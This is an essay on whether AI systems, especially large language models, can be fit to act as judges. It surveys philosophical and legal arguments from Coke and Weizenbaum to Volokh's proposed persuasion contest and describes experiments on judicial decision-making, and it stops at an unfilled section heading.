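# Can an AI system be qualified to judge legal disputes?

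## What judges do, and where the doubt about machines came from

Adjudication means deciding a dispute between parties by applying law to facts after hearing both sides. Human judges do this in every legal system, and since the 1970s lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether a machine could do it too. The question became practical with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers first train to continue large amounts of text, and then to follow instructions and reason. An LLM can read a contract, look up the statute that governs it and draft a judgment that a lawyer might think a colleague wrote. People who agree that LLMs can do these things still disagree about whether they are fit to judge, often because they have different parts of a judge's work in mind.

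The answer also depends a good deal on who makes the final decision. An AI judge is an AI system whose output is the binding decision. In AI-assisted judging, a human decides, and the AI system researches, summarises or drafts. The distinction is clear in principle, but a human who signs every draft without reading it is largely leaving the decision to the AI system.

### One unpaid invoice

Suppose a builder retiles a bathroom for an agreed £4,000 and then sends an invoice for £4,800. The homeowner pays nothing. She says the tiles are crooked, the shower floor leaks, and she never agreed to the extra £800. The builder says she agreed to it on the doorstep, when he found rot under the old floor.

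The judge starts by hearing both sides, which means each has to learn what the other alleges and get a chance to answer it. When the builder sees the photographs of the leak, he may reply that a plumber caused it a month later.

The judge must then establish the facts. Nobody recorded the doorstep conversation, so the judge has two recollections and perhaps a text message from the next morning thanking the builder for "sorting the floor", and must decide whom to believe. If the judge finds neither account convincing, the party who had to prove the point loses on it.

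Next the judge identifies and interprets the law. Some legal norms are rules, which fix the outcome once the judge has found certain facts. In England a claim on an ordinary contract lapses after six years, so once the dates are known there is little left to argue about. Other norms are standards, which leave evaluation to the judge. The builder had to work with reasonable care and skill, and measuring the tiles won't settle whether he did. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, points out that words like "reasonably" and "negligently" mix law with fact, so a legal system can assign them either to the fact-finder or to whoever declares the law. That choice matters a lot for a machine, because a human who types in "the builder was careless" has already done the hard part of the judging.

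There may also be a precedent, an earlier decision that later courts must follow or should take into account. Suppose a higher court held that a customer who keeps slightly defective work must pay the price minus the cost of repairs. To apply that ruling, the judge has to decide whether a leaking shower is a slight defect.

Even then, the law may not settle which of two honest repair estimates to accept, or whether the homeowner, who has no lawyer, should get another two weeks to find an expert. Discretion is the judge's freedom to choose when the law does not settle the outcome.

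Lawyers have long disagreed about how much of judging works this way. Formalism is the view, or the habit, of deciding cases by legal materials alone. Legal realists hold that policy, morality and circumstance also influence judges, whatever reasons they give in their opinions. A realist would therefore ask whether this judge has ever had trouble with a builder. D'Amato imagines a judge with an unconscious bias towards litigants who behave deferentially, and asks whether anyone would want to keep that part of human judgment. The question is fair, but the same responsiveness to people may also lead a judge to give the homeowner the extra fortnight.

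Finally, the judge makes a binding order and gives reasons for it, so that the losing party can see why they lost and a higher court can check the decision. If the homeowner still refuses to pay, officers of the state can seize her property.

### What storage, search and learning add

Sceptics usually argue against a machine that can store all the law, search it and learn from past cases. An LLM does each of these in its own way. It stores the law mostly indirectly, in billions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights so that they hold much of the content of statutes, judgments and textbooks, but as tendencies to produce certain words rather than as documents. A model may therefore reproduce a famous provision word for word and get an obscure one subtly wrong. Search partly makes up for this, because software connected to the model queries a legal database and adds the documents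 it finds to the context, the text available to the model while it works. The model learns mainly during training, before it is given any case to decide. It can pick up a pattern from examples in its context, but its weights don't change, so one ruling doesn't affect the next unless a developer retrains the model or someone adds the ruling to the database.

In the builder's case, storage helps identify the law on defective work. Search helps check that the precedent exists and still stands, and helps find one text message among two hundred pages of exhibits. Learning helps with drafting reasons. It also helps with interpreting and applying the law, because a model trained on thousands of disputes about bad workmanship has a basis for predicting how a court would treat a leaking floor. But stored law, however extensive, doesn't show which of two people remembers the doorstep conversation correctly,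 and a bailiff isn't obliged to act on a model's output just because the model is capable.

*Automating the science and art of judging* (Chamberland, 2024) raises the concern that automation favours formalism from the outset. It argues that people must put a task in formal terms before they can automate it, and that this strengthens the side of judging that resembles a science (precedent, consistency) while undermining the side that resembles an art (equity, emotion). That seems right for a program in which programmers write down every step, but it applies less clearly to an LLM, which learns regularities from texts without its developers writing out a theory of judging. Some of those regularities may be the ones realists talk about, so researchers would have to test a particular model to find out which way it leans.

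### Artificial reason

The idea that judging takes more than intelligence is much older than computers. In November 1607 the Archbishop of Canterbury told James I that judges were only the king's delegates, and that the king could take cases from them and decide those cases himself. Sir Edward Coke, chief justice of the Common Pleas, objected. James answered that the law rested on reason, and that he had reason just as the judges did. According to Coke's account in *Prohibitions del Roy*, he granted that the king had great natural gifts but said that his subjects' cases required "the artificiall reason and judgment of Law", an art that takes long study and experience. "Artificial" here means acquired by training. This is Coke's own version of the quarrel, and it was not printed until 1656, after his death.

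The passage is an awkward fit for a machine. James had intelligence but no legal learning, whereas an LLM's training may include more law than any judge could read. If artificial reason comes from long study of the books, the model has a better claim to it than the king did. It is less clear how Coke's requirement of experience applies to a model. But Coke also had an argument that would have held even if James had studied law for twenty years. Coke argued that judgments come from the court, whose judges have sworn to do justice according to law, and that a party wronged by the king's own judgment would have no remedy.

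Later in the same century, the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a universal language so precise that people could settle their disputes by computation. *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (Smith, 1998) gives his motto as "Calculemus!", or "Let us calculate".

### McCarthy and Weizenbaum

John McCarthy, who headed Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1970s, had a hope similar to Leibniz's. *Idle Worship*, a magazine review from the 1980s, quotes him as saying that only the lack of "a sufficiently powerful logical calculus" had kept people from formalising every aspect of the real world. He also challenged people to say what judges know that we cannot tell a computer.

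Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, answered in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He was uneasy because of how people had responded to DOCTOR, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. D'Amato recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and that some psychiatrists foresaw computers treating several hundred patients an hour. McCarthy reviewed the book harshly. Greenberger (1977), in *Book-review complaint*, a letter to *Physics Today*, called the choice of reviewer "letting the wolf tend the sheep".

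McCarthy took the book to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied making that claim and said he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He argued that a computer gets its knowledge of the world through a different history from a human being's, so its intelligence must stay alien to a certain range of human affairs. He had in mind what people know through having a body, such as the feel of another person's hand, or through the fear of death. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage from the book in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions, and may even get some of them right, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

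McCarthy asked about knowledge and got an answer that was largely about ethics. If we apply that answer to the bathroom floor dispute, an alien intelligence seems able to understand almost everything about the six-year time limit. It might have more difficulty judging whether a reasonable person would put up with this shower, or whether a nervous witness is lying. Unlike any machine in 1976, an LLM has read what millions of people wrote about fear, touch and bad plumbing, but philosophers still dispute whether reading about such things amounts to understanding them.

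### D'Amato's machine and Smith's two errors

A year after Weizenbaum's book, D'Amato, an American law professor, divided the question into "can" and "should". For the first part, he assumed, without trying to prove it, that legal theorists had made the law completely determinable, so that even the hardest case had an answer in existing law and judges had no discretion. He also assumed that the computer would always give the same decision on the same facts, which an LLM is not guaranteed to do. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart had left judges fairly wide discretion, and Ronald Dworkin and others were trying to eliminate it. D'Amato wanted to know what society would gain or lose if they succeeded.

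His machine is statistical. Researchers read the reported cases and enter the facts that mattered to each court, together with the result, +1 if the plaintiff won and −1 if the defendant did. A multiple regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the past results. In the usual textbook form, a new case gets

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x records a fact and each b is the weight that the old cases imply for it. A positive score means that the plaintiff wins, and a score near zero means that the law is closely divided. The builder might get 0.476. A higher court could review everything between −0.05 and 0.05. Humans would still find the facts, since D'Amato knew of no computer, built or planned, that could determine what had happened in the world. The method has an obvious weakness. A plain sum weighs each fact separately, unless someone enters combinations as facts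 of their own, and legal facts tend to matter in combination: the leak counts against the builder only if he laid the floor.

D'Amato was more cautious about whether computers should replace judges than his title suggests. He would have begun with preliminary questions, such as which court has jurisdiction or which state's law applies, because parties spend heavily on them and a mistake does limited harm. He thought criminal cases were the worst place to start. He accepted that precedent would freeze, since new decisions would reflect old ones, and he left reform to legislatures. He conceded that Weizenbaum might be right about substantive law, and that a machine without empathy could produce bizarre results. But he complained that Weizenbaum ignored cost, since for most people the alternative to a computer therapist was no therapist. D'Amato admitted that this argument does not apply directly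 to courts, because parties do not pay their judges. They do pay lawyers, though, and a builder owed £800 may well decide that suing isn't worth the expense.

J.C. Smith, who founded an AI research project at the University of British Columbia's law faculty, thought the question rested on two delusions. The first, "Descartes' Error", a name borrowed from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, is the belief that intelligence can exist apart from a human body. Damasio described patients with damage to the emotional part of the brain who could work out the best plan but could not act on it. Smith concluded that human intelligence needs emotion, because intelligence needs the capacity to act and action needs emotion. The second, "Leibnitz's Fallacy", is the belief that all human thought can be expressed in a mathematically precise language.

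Damasio's patients give the first charge only limited support. They are evidence about how human brains get from a plan to an act, but they don't show that feelings are necessary to produce a sound ruling. D'Amato's machine would print its 0.476 without any feelings. The second charge does apply to a machine that works from a fixed list of coded facts. It applies less to an LLM, which takes in the parties' own words and needs no perfect language. Smith's 1998 claim that no computer managed language as well as a two-year-old is also out of date. Smith accepted that if machines ever came to do any work a person can do, they could very likely adjudicate at least some disputes.

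### Can it, and should anyone let it?

Jaap van den Herik had by then taken the opposite view. In his 1991 inaugural lecture as professor of legal informatics at Leiden, he predicted that computers would one day judge better than people, and tentatively named the year 2984. Schmidt (2007), in *Ought Computers Adjudicate?*, recalls a second prediction from the same lecture, that after three months of impeccable advice the computer becomes the adjudicator, whatever anyone thinks of it. On that view, a good enough record of advising judges is all an AI system needs to become one.

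Schmidt, a colleague at Leiden, doubted it. Computers play excellent chess, yet people still hold tournaments for human players. The comparison is loose, because chess players enter tournaments for pleasure and most people go to court for other reasons. But it shows that better performance does not by itself decide who gets the job. Evidence about performance can establish whether a machine can judge a particular kind of dispute. Whether people should let it do so also depends on what they want from a court besides correct rulings, and on Coke's old point about office and remedy.

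Schmidt tried to put the second question in a form that someone could argue about. He wrote the overall legitimacy of an organisation, meaning roughly whether a community has good reason to keep it, as

AL = f[R] − g[I]

where R stands for the values that the organisation returns, I for the values that people invest in it, and f and g for whatever way that community has of adding them up. Below zero, the organisation has lost its justification. He applied the same test separately to those who run the courts, those who work in them and the public, and a negative result for any one group counts against the arrangement. A machine could thus give faster and more accurate rulings and still fail, if the public valued something else that only a human judge returned. Since many of these values have no number, the formula cannot deliver a verdict. It does oblige both sides to name the values they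 are counting, and Schmidt remarks that in more than 35 years as a lawyer he had never heard anyone ask why *judges* ought to adjudicate.

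## Choose the standard: good rulings, or understanding as well

Anyone testing whether an AI system is fit to work as a judge must first decide what counts as passing. An output test looks only at the decisions and opinions the system produces. A stricter standard also requires the system to understand what it is doing, or to reach its decisions on the right grounds. If good output is enough, a well-designed output test can settle whether the system is fit, but under the stricter standard a system could pass every such test and still be unfit.

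### Volokh's contest

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, defended the output test at a time when no program could write a decent legal brief. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, starts from medicine. If something diagnoses illnesses reliably enough, we should use it, whether or not we want to call it intelligent. He thinks we should treat judges in the same way, and proposes a contest:

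1. Choose the right humans for comparison. The system has to do as well as the average judge it would replace, so a candidate for the US Supreme Court competes with experienced appeal judges and not with ordinary trial judges.
2. Give the system and, say, ten such judges the same cases, and have each of them write opinions. Bare results won't do. People may trust a human judge's character, but with a machine they have only the written reasons to go on.
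3. Show the opinions to a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, without telling them which ones a machine wrote.
4. Ask which opinions persuaded them. It isn't enough for a reader to admire the craft of an opinion. The reader has to come away believing that the result is right.
5. Pass the system if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average human judge does.

Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the steel driver of American folklore who beat a steam drill in a race and died of the effort. Henry's victory made no difference in the long run, because the railway couldn't hire a team of John Henrys and only needed a drill that beat the average team.

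Volokh uses persuasion as the measure because lawyers disagree about which answers are correct, and a single lawyer may find several answers defensible. But a reader persuaded by an opinion thinks its result is correct, by whatever idea of correctness that reader holds. Volokh asks how anyone could sensibly tell an AI judge that its rulings keep convincing them but that it is still bad at judging. He treats fact-finding separately because the organisers can test it with cases where they know what really happened.

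The system would begin as a drafter, with a human judge checking each draft. If judges almost never had to change its drafts, and it also won the contest, Volokh would promote it to judge, as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. Van den Herik had predicted that a system that gave good advice would end up deciding cases, whether or not people approved. Volokh argues that this should happen, provided that Americans first amend their constitutions to allow it and that engineers can protect the system against hacking.

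He also sketches how such a system might pick a winner. Let R be the set of possible results, M(r) the most persuasive opinion the system can write for result r, and P the persuasiveness of an opinion to the relevant readers. The system chooses

r* = the r in R for which P(M(r)) is highest

and issues M(r*) as its judgment. In the dispute over the bathroom floor, it would write one opinion holding that the leak is a slight defect and another holding that it isn't, rate both, and publish the one with the higher rating.

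This seems the weak point of the contest. A good enough writer might produce an opinion for each side that would persuade a reader who saw only that one. The panel's agreement would then be evidence that the opinion was well written more than that the result was right. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. That is some protection, but an AI could write five hundred drafts and keep the one that scored best with readers like those on the panel, which no advocate could do. Organisers could reduce the problem by giving the panel the best opinion for each side, or by having panel members decide the case before they read any opinions.

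Even that repair would not satisfy the critics of the output test. Their arguments differ a good deal in which machines they apply to.

### Kant's regress

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant separated having a rule from being able to tell whether a case falls under it. He called the second ability judgement, and argued that no further rule could supply it:

1. To apply a rule, someone has to recognise that the case in front of them falls under it.
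2. If another rule tells them how to recognise this, they have to apply that rule too, and the same need arises again.
3. The chain of rules has to stop somewhere, so at some point people apply a rule without another rule to guide them.
4. Therefore anyone who applies rules needs an ability that does not itself consist of rules.

In the builder's case, the precedent leaves the judge to decide whether the leak is a slight defect. A court might add that a defect is slight if repairs cost less than a tenth of the price, but then someone has to decide whether taking up the whole floor to reach one bad joint counts as a repair. One of Kant's examples was a judge who knows many excellent legal rules but still misapplies them.

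This is an argument against machines only if a machine has nothing except rules. That was a fair description of the legal expert systems of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote down conditions and consequences and left a human to type in whether the defect was slight. But it describes an LLM poorly, because an LLM learns from examples how "slight" is used, without anyone giving it a rule.

The computer still follows exact instructions at every moment, but these are instructions to multiply and add numbers. The hardware carries them out without having to recognise anything as an instance of a legal concept, so the regress stops in the circuits, much as it presumably stops somewhere in a human judge's brain.

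Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement. He called them its go-cart, after the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk, and added that people without natural talent can never do without them. He might well have said the same of an LLM. An examiner can test that claim by seeing how the model handles disputes unlike its examples.

So the regress counts against a system that works only from written rules, and it explains why storing all the law could never be enough for a machine or a person. It does not show that a learned system lacks the ability Kant had in mind.

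### Following a rule and merely matching it

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding two. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists on having gone on in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers fit the teacher's rule, but they also fit a different rule that nobody had in mind. Someone can therefore match a rule so far without following it, and Wittgenstein looked for the difference in the shared practice of teaching, using and correcting rules.

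Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, two Canadian law professors, applied the idea to judges. Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, suppose that surgeons operate on the injured American chief justice and discover a machine that believes it is human. Nobody had given it a political agenda. In Kerr and Mathen's story its makers "programmed [it] to learn how to learn", sent it to Harvard Law School and then left it alone, so the argument covers learning systems as well as hand-written programs. The passages that Volokh quotes from their paper come to this:

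1. To follow a rule, one has to take part in the way of life that gives the rule its meaning, and that takes a certain social history.
2. One also has to give the rule normative weight, which means treating it as something one ought to do.
3. An AI has had no childhood or adolescence among people who live by the law, and it is hard to see how the law could carry such weight for it.
4. So an AI's rulings may match the law without the AI following the law, and a judge has to follow it.

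The summary of their paper concludes cautiously that an AI "may not be able to" judge. Balkinization's *John Roberts* (2014), by the scholar who commented on the paper at a conference, reports the conclusion more bluntly, saying that robots cannot be judges even if they fool everyone. Kerr later told Axios, for *Can judging be automated?*, that "the process is the point of the exercise".

The idea of normative weight is close to what H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view. Knowlton (2023), in *HLA Hart's Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials*, explains it with Hart's example of a traffic light. An outside observer can learn that cars stop when the light turns red, and can predict the next stop very well, but for the drivers the red light is a reason to stop. Knowlton argues that a machine cannot take the drivers' view, because this requires self-criticism and a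 machine learns of its mistakes only when someone outside tells it. The claim about mistakes is out of date, since current models often review their own drafts and correct errors that nobody has pointed out. Whether this means they hold themselves to a standard, in Hart's sense, is still open to dispute.

Volokh answers with two imaginary machines. Programmers have given Judge Hal the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them by comparing each with the binding precedents. Volokh would prefer whichever machine's opinions the panel finds more consistent with the law, and he sees no reason to favor Hal for "really" following rules.

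Wittgenstein's views are hard for either side to use. He did not think that a private inner process distinguishes following a rule from matching it, so he gives little help to a critic who wants to look inside the machine and report that it isn't following rules. He also thought that human justifications run out. *Bedrock Rules* (Nickles, 2021) quotes the passage: "If I have exhausted the justifications I have reached bedrock". At that point, Wittgenstein was inclined to say that this is simply what he does. A judge pressed long enough about why this leak is not slight will also run out of justifications.

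The robot chief justice also seems to have had much of the social history the argument requires. It studied with other law students and worked for decades among lawyers who could correct it. It had no childhood, but it isn't obvious why that should matter for contract law, though it might for child custody law. An LLM has less experience of legal practice than that robot had. It has learned from written records of legal practice, and people corrected many of its answers during training, but it has never had a client or lost an appeal.

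The pupil, however, does pose a difficulty for Volokh. Ten opinions on ten issues are like the pupil's series up to 1,000. A system could satisfy the panel on all ten and then depart from the pattern in the eleventh case. Human judges can do that too, but we have long experience of how people with a similar education tend to continue, and much less with any new model. Requiring a shared human history would exclude any machine that did not grow up among people, whereas the worry about the eleventh case is greater for some systems than for others, and more testing can reduce it.

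### Tom, Chris and the syntax monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), the legal philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi seeks an objection to AI judges that would hold even if nobody could tell a machine's opinions from a judge's. He imagines a creature that knows every statistical regularity in every text and can use them to predict, word for word, the judgment a human judge would have written. He compares it with a Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who can make the same prediction from the positions of particles.

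Suppose the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The only true explanation of the order is that certain patterns of letters occur with certain frequencies in certain documents. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that if a human judge could offer no better explanation, Tom could reasonably dismiss the order and not pay. But nothing would be lost if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts markets, because the economist was already relying on correlations.

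The argument runs as follows:

1. In any legal system worth having, a valid decision rests on a normative basis, meaning something that at least attempts to justify it, such as a rule or a precedent.
2. Data-driven AI, however advanced, produces its decisions on the basis of correlations, perhaps with some causal inference.
3. A correlation does not even attempt to justify a ruling.
4. So the decisions of such a system lack the basis that valid decisions need, even when they are correct and come with a convincing opinion.

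His standard is very low. A judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets it, because a rule is the right kind of thing to cite. He doesn't claim that machines lack consciousness, and he is willing to grant that the monster understands every word it writes.

Volokh said that an AI judge should give reasons *supporting* its decision, which need not be the reasons why it reached that decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi regards such reasons as justification after the event, which onlookers could have supplied just as well. His best point is that when the law leaves several outcomes defensible, the chosen outcome is right partly because it came from a procedure people could defend in advance, and they could defend deciding for reasons but not predicting text. Volokh's contest is also weakest in these cases, because opposite opinions might each persuade the panel.

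I find the claim about correlations harder to accept. "It decided on the basis of correlations" describes a mechanism, and we could also describe a human judge's mechanism in terms of neurons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi expects this reply and answers that neurons correspond to the electric currents in a computer, that statistical processing is one level higher, and that humans reason at that higher level. But he assumes that statistics is the highest level at which we can usefully describe the machine.

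Suppose a model reads in a statute that claims lapse after six years, works out that a builder sued after seven, and dismisses the claim. Suppose also that it would have let the claim proceed if the statute had said ten. Then "the claim was late" explains the ruling at least as well as any statement about the model's weights does. If the model also understands what it reads, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi is willing to grant, it is hard to say what is missing.

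He also argues that when people say an AI *decides*, they really mean that it predicts what humans would regard as right. His example is a program that flags hate speech by predicting which posts a human moderator would flag. This describes the moderation program well, and also the first stage of an LLM's training. It fits less well once developers have rewarded a model for solving problems correctly, whether or not a person would have found the answer. Computers can check fewer answers in law than in mathematics, so the description may still be closer to the truth for legal work.

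Volokh's other reply is that human judges are opaque too. They often cannot say with confidence why they believed a witness, but react first and then look for a persuasive explanation. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if human rulings also lack a proper basis, that is a problem for the courts and does not justify using machines. He adds that we only suspect this defect in human judges, whereas we know the machine has it. His answer is logically fair, but an examiner is choosing between two candidates, and a defect that both may have is no reason to reject only one of them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concedes that juries are a harder problem for his argument because they give no reasons at all, and says he may have to limit it to trials without a jury.

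He intends the argument to cover all present and future AI except an artificial general intelligence "that has a mind of its own", which he sets aside as science fiction. But its premises limit it to systems that work by correlation. It would not apply to a program that used hand-written legal rules, which would be open to Kant's regress instead. An LLM largely avoids the regress but is open to the syntax monster.

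### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is what computers do very well, including pattern recognition. Judgement is deliberation by someone committed to getting the world right and answerable for it. Smith argues that to judge, one has to grasp that there is a world beyond one's description of it, care whether the description is true, and be prepared to give it up when it does not fit the world. In his view, computers work on representations that matter to us, but nothing is at stake for the computers themselves. He concludes that they reckon rather than judge, and that we should not give them work that calls for judgement.

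If the homeowner's photographs show grey tiles but the invoice is for white ones, a system that only reckons might estimate the cost of repairing the grey floor. Someone exercising judgement would ask whether the photographs show the right bathroom.

Part of this distinction shows up in behaviour. An examiner can put the wrong photographs in the file and see whether the system notices. If it does, it has done one of the things that judgement requires, and the remaining question is whether it also has to care. The parties may say that they want a ruling about the right bathroom, whether or not the judge cares. Cantwell Smith could answer that only those who care about the truth will reliably notice all the ways a file can be wrong. That may be true of people, but for machines it is a prediction, and tests can provide evidence against it. His claim is about the kinds of AI that people had built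 or proposed when he wrote, and it does not require him to say that no machine could ever judge.

### What a court would do and what it should do

*Algorithms and adjudication* (Lucy, 2023) describes a widely reported study in which Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Their program used the 2,000 most common phrases of one to four words in the sample cases, and clusters of similar phrases. It got the outcome right 79% of the time on average.

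A lawyer advising a client could use a forecast like that. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes even wrote that by the law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact." But a judge's decision is correct when it matches what the law requires, and a perfect predictor of what courts do would reproduce their mistakes. D'Amato's regression had this fault, since it took its weights from past results, good and bad. A judge who asks what her own court will decide in a case also faces a circular question, because the answer depends on what she is about to decide.

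Bennett Moses (2024) argues in *Artificial intelligence* that exercising judgment is different from both predicting an outcome and simulating the text of an opinion. She compares courts with elections. Even if opinion polls almost always matched the vote, we would not want them to replace elections, because what matters is that the voters decide. Similarly, she argues, how a judge reaches a decision matters as much as its content, even if no observer could tell the difference.

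The comparison with voting works better for some rulings than for others. Voters may choose whom they like, so a vote only has to match the voter's own choice to be right. A judge applying a six-year time limit has no such freedom. If she and a machine both count the years correctly, it is hard to see what the machine's ruling lacks. The comparison is much stronger when the law leaves her a choice, such as whether to give the homeowner another fortnight to find an expert.

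The objection to prediction also depends on what people ask the system to do. They can ask an LLM what a particular court would probably decide, or what the law requires and why, and the answers may differ. Past decisions still influence the model however the question is worded, but unlike the phrase-counting program, an LLM can do more than forecast.

Bennett Moses imagines a computer copy of a judge's brain that exercises the same judgment as the original, and she would have three worries even about that. First, people might not accept the copy as legitimate. Second, a copy of an eighteenth-century judge could learn new legal doctrine but might never come to see women and non-white people as equals. Third, the copy would not live under the law it applied. Human judges have a reason not to rule arbitrarily because they know the rules they lay down could be used against them, but prison or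 a large award of damages would not mean the same to a machine.

This last worry applies to any machine, however well it understands the law, because it is about who should hold power over people. Its strength depends on how much the prospect of living under their own rulings restrains judges. Few judges expect to face eviction or deportation, though they rule on both. Appeals and outside audits might restrain a machine in other ways.

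### An arbitrator in the Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of instructions. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the instructions to hand back answers that make sense to them. Seo (2024), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective*, summarises Searle's conclusion that performing the functions of a mind is not enough for understanding. If Searle is right, this holds for every computer program, including one learned from data.

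Suppose the man in the room is an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties appoint by contract. Two companies pass in a dispute about a late shipment and receive an award that is fair, well reasoned and correct in law. Searle's argument would show that the man did not understand their dispute, but not that anything was wrong with the award. The companies may have wanted a sound decision, quickly and at low cost, and not needed the arbitrator to be conscious.

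Broyde and Mei (2024) take this practical approach in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration*. They set aside whether an AI is a person and argue that American arbitration law lets parties choose an AI arbitrator if both agree. When informed and sensible adults make that choice, they say, outsiders have no right to forbid it on the grounds that the machine lacks empathy. Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group could reach such an agreement by settling on a set of test cases and a range of acceptable results, then endorsing the arbitrator only if it stayed within that range.

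I think this is a good answer for the two companies. It is less good for a homeowner who accepted arbitration by ticking a box under forty pages of terms, and it is no answer for a criminal defendant, who never chose to be in court. Even willing parties need some assurance that the award will be sound in their particular dispute. Seo warns that fluent language can make a system seem to have the functions of judgement when important ones are absent. So even people who care only about the decision have a practical reason to ask about understanding, because they want to know whether the good results will continue in unusual cases.

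### What the examiner has to test

An examiner who chooses good rulings as the standard needs a contest like Volokh's, using the kind of cases the system would decide and the kind of judges it would replace. The cases should be new, so that the system's training data cannot contain the answers. The readers should not know who wrote each opinion, and should see the strongest opinion for each side. Since output is the only evidence on this standard, the sample has to include plenty of unusual cases. The examiner should report those results separately, because a system can have an excellent average and still fail the one litigant in fifty whose dispute fits no pattern.

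An examiner who also requires understanding has to say what that means before testing for it. Several parts of it leave traces that outsiders can check:

- Does the ruling change when the examiner changes the governing rule, and stay the same when only the wording of the file changes?
- Does the system notice when the file is wrong, as with the photographs of another bathroom?
- Have its developers and users set it to work out what the law requires, or to forecast what a court would do?
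- Does it still reason sensibly when none of the usual precedents fits?

These tests don't show that the machine has a mind, and no accepted test would. An examiner who fully accepts Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument has no reason to test a data-driven system, because no result could make it fit to decide. The examiner would instead check whether the human making the decision reads the file and forms her own view before seeing the machine's draft. Ebrahimi Afrouzi doubts that overworked judges would resist simply affirming what the machine had written, and points out that if they did decide everything afresh, the machine's decision would be redundant.

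A legislature has to decide whether to require that a judge grow up in the community or live under its law. If it does, no test can qualify an AI system, and the legislature can skip the contest between the system's rulings and those of human judges. Otherwise the contest should come first, whether the standard is good rulings alone or understanding as well, because a system that writes worse rulings than the judges it would replace is unfit regardless of what it understands.

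## Test whether it applies the law

It is easiest to score an AI system against human judges when someone has fixed the right answer beforehand. Reported cases rarely allow this, because the best evidence of the right answer is usually the judgment itself, and a model may have been trained on that judgment. Invented cases largely avoid both problems. They also let an examiner change only the law, to see whether the judge responds to it, or only the defendant's personality, to see whether something other than the law influences the rulings.

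Before LLMs were good enough to take part, legal scholars had already run two experiments of this kind on US federal judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), University of Chicago law professor Eric Posner and his coauthor Saran gave models the case file from the first experiment, about a war crimes appeal. They later did the same with the second, about a car accident.

### The general's appeal

The first experiment adapts the case of Momčilo Perišić. As chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff in the 1990s, he supplied Bosnian Serb forces that killed and wounded Muslim civilians. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting their crimes. Its appeal judges reversed the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

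Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, turned this into an appeal on a single point of law, whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction. The case file, reproduced in the experiment's *Online Appendix* (2026), leaves little else to argue about. The parties agree that the defendant knew of the atrocities, and the prosecution accepts that he must go free if the law requires specific direction. The judges had 55 minutes and worked alone on tablets. They could read the agreed facts, a brief from each side, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision.

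The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received the *Šainović* decision, which held that specific direction is not required and so favours affirming (upholding) the conviction. Others received *Vasiljević*, which describes an aider and abettor as someone whose acts are "specifically directed" to assist a crime, and so favours reversing the conviction. Some judges decided the appeal of Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. The others decided the appeal of Borislav Vuković, an unrepentant Serb nationalist who ridiculed the tribunal. What the men said and did after the war has no obvious bearing on whether their wartime support was a crime. Combining the two precedents with the two defendants gives four versions of the case, known as a 2×2 design.

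Spamann and Klöhn surveyed law professors, who expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. Among the 31 judges who took part, the precedent had no detectable effect, while the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percent. The experimenters then gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students' rulings depended on the precedent and not on the defendant, a result that *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) calls "diametrically opposed" to the judges' result.

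The experiment had only thirty-one judges, and *Vasiljević* is a rather weak precedent because it mentions specific direction only while explaining a different doctrine. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) addressed both problems. It covered 299 judges in seven countries, including the Americans, and used a much stronger precedent outside the United States. This precedent was a disguised version of the real Perišić appeal decision, so its facts were exactly the same. The effect of precedent was still barely detectable, and its estimated size was smaller than that of the defendant's character.

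### GPT-4o on the same file

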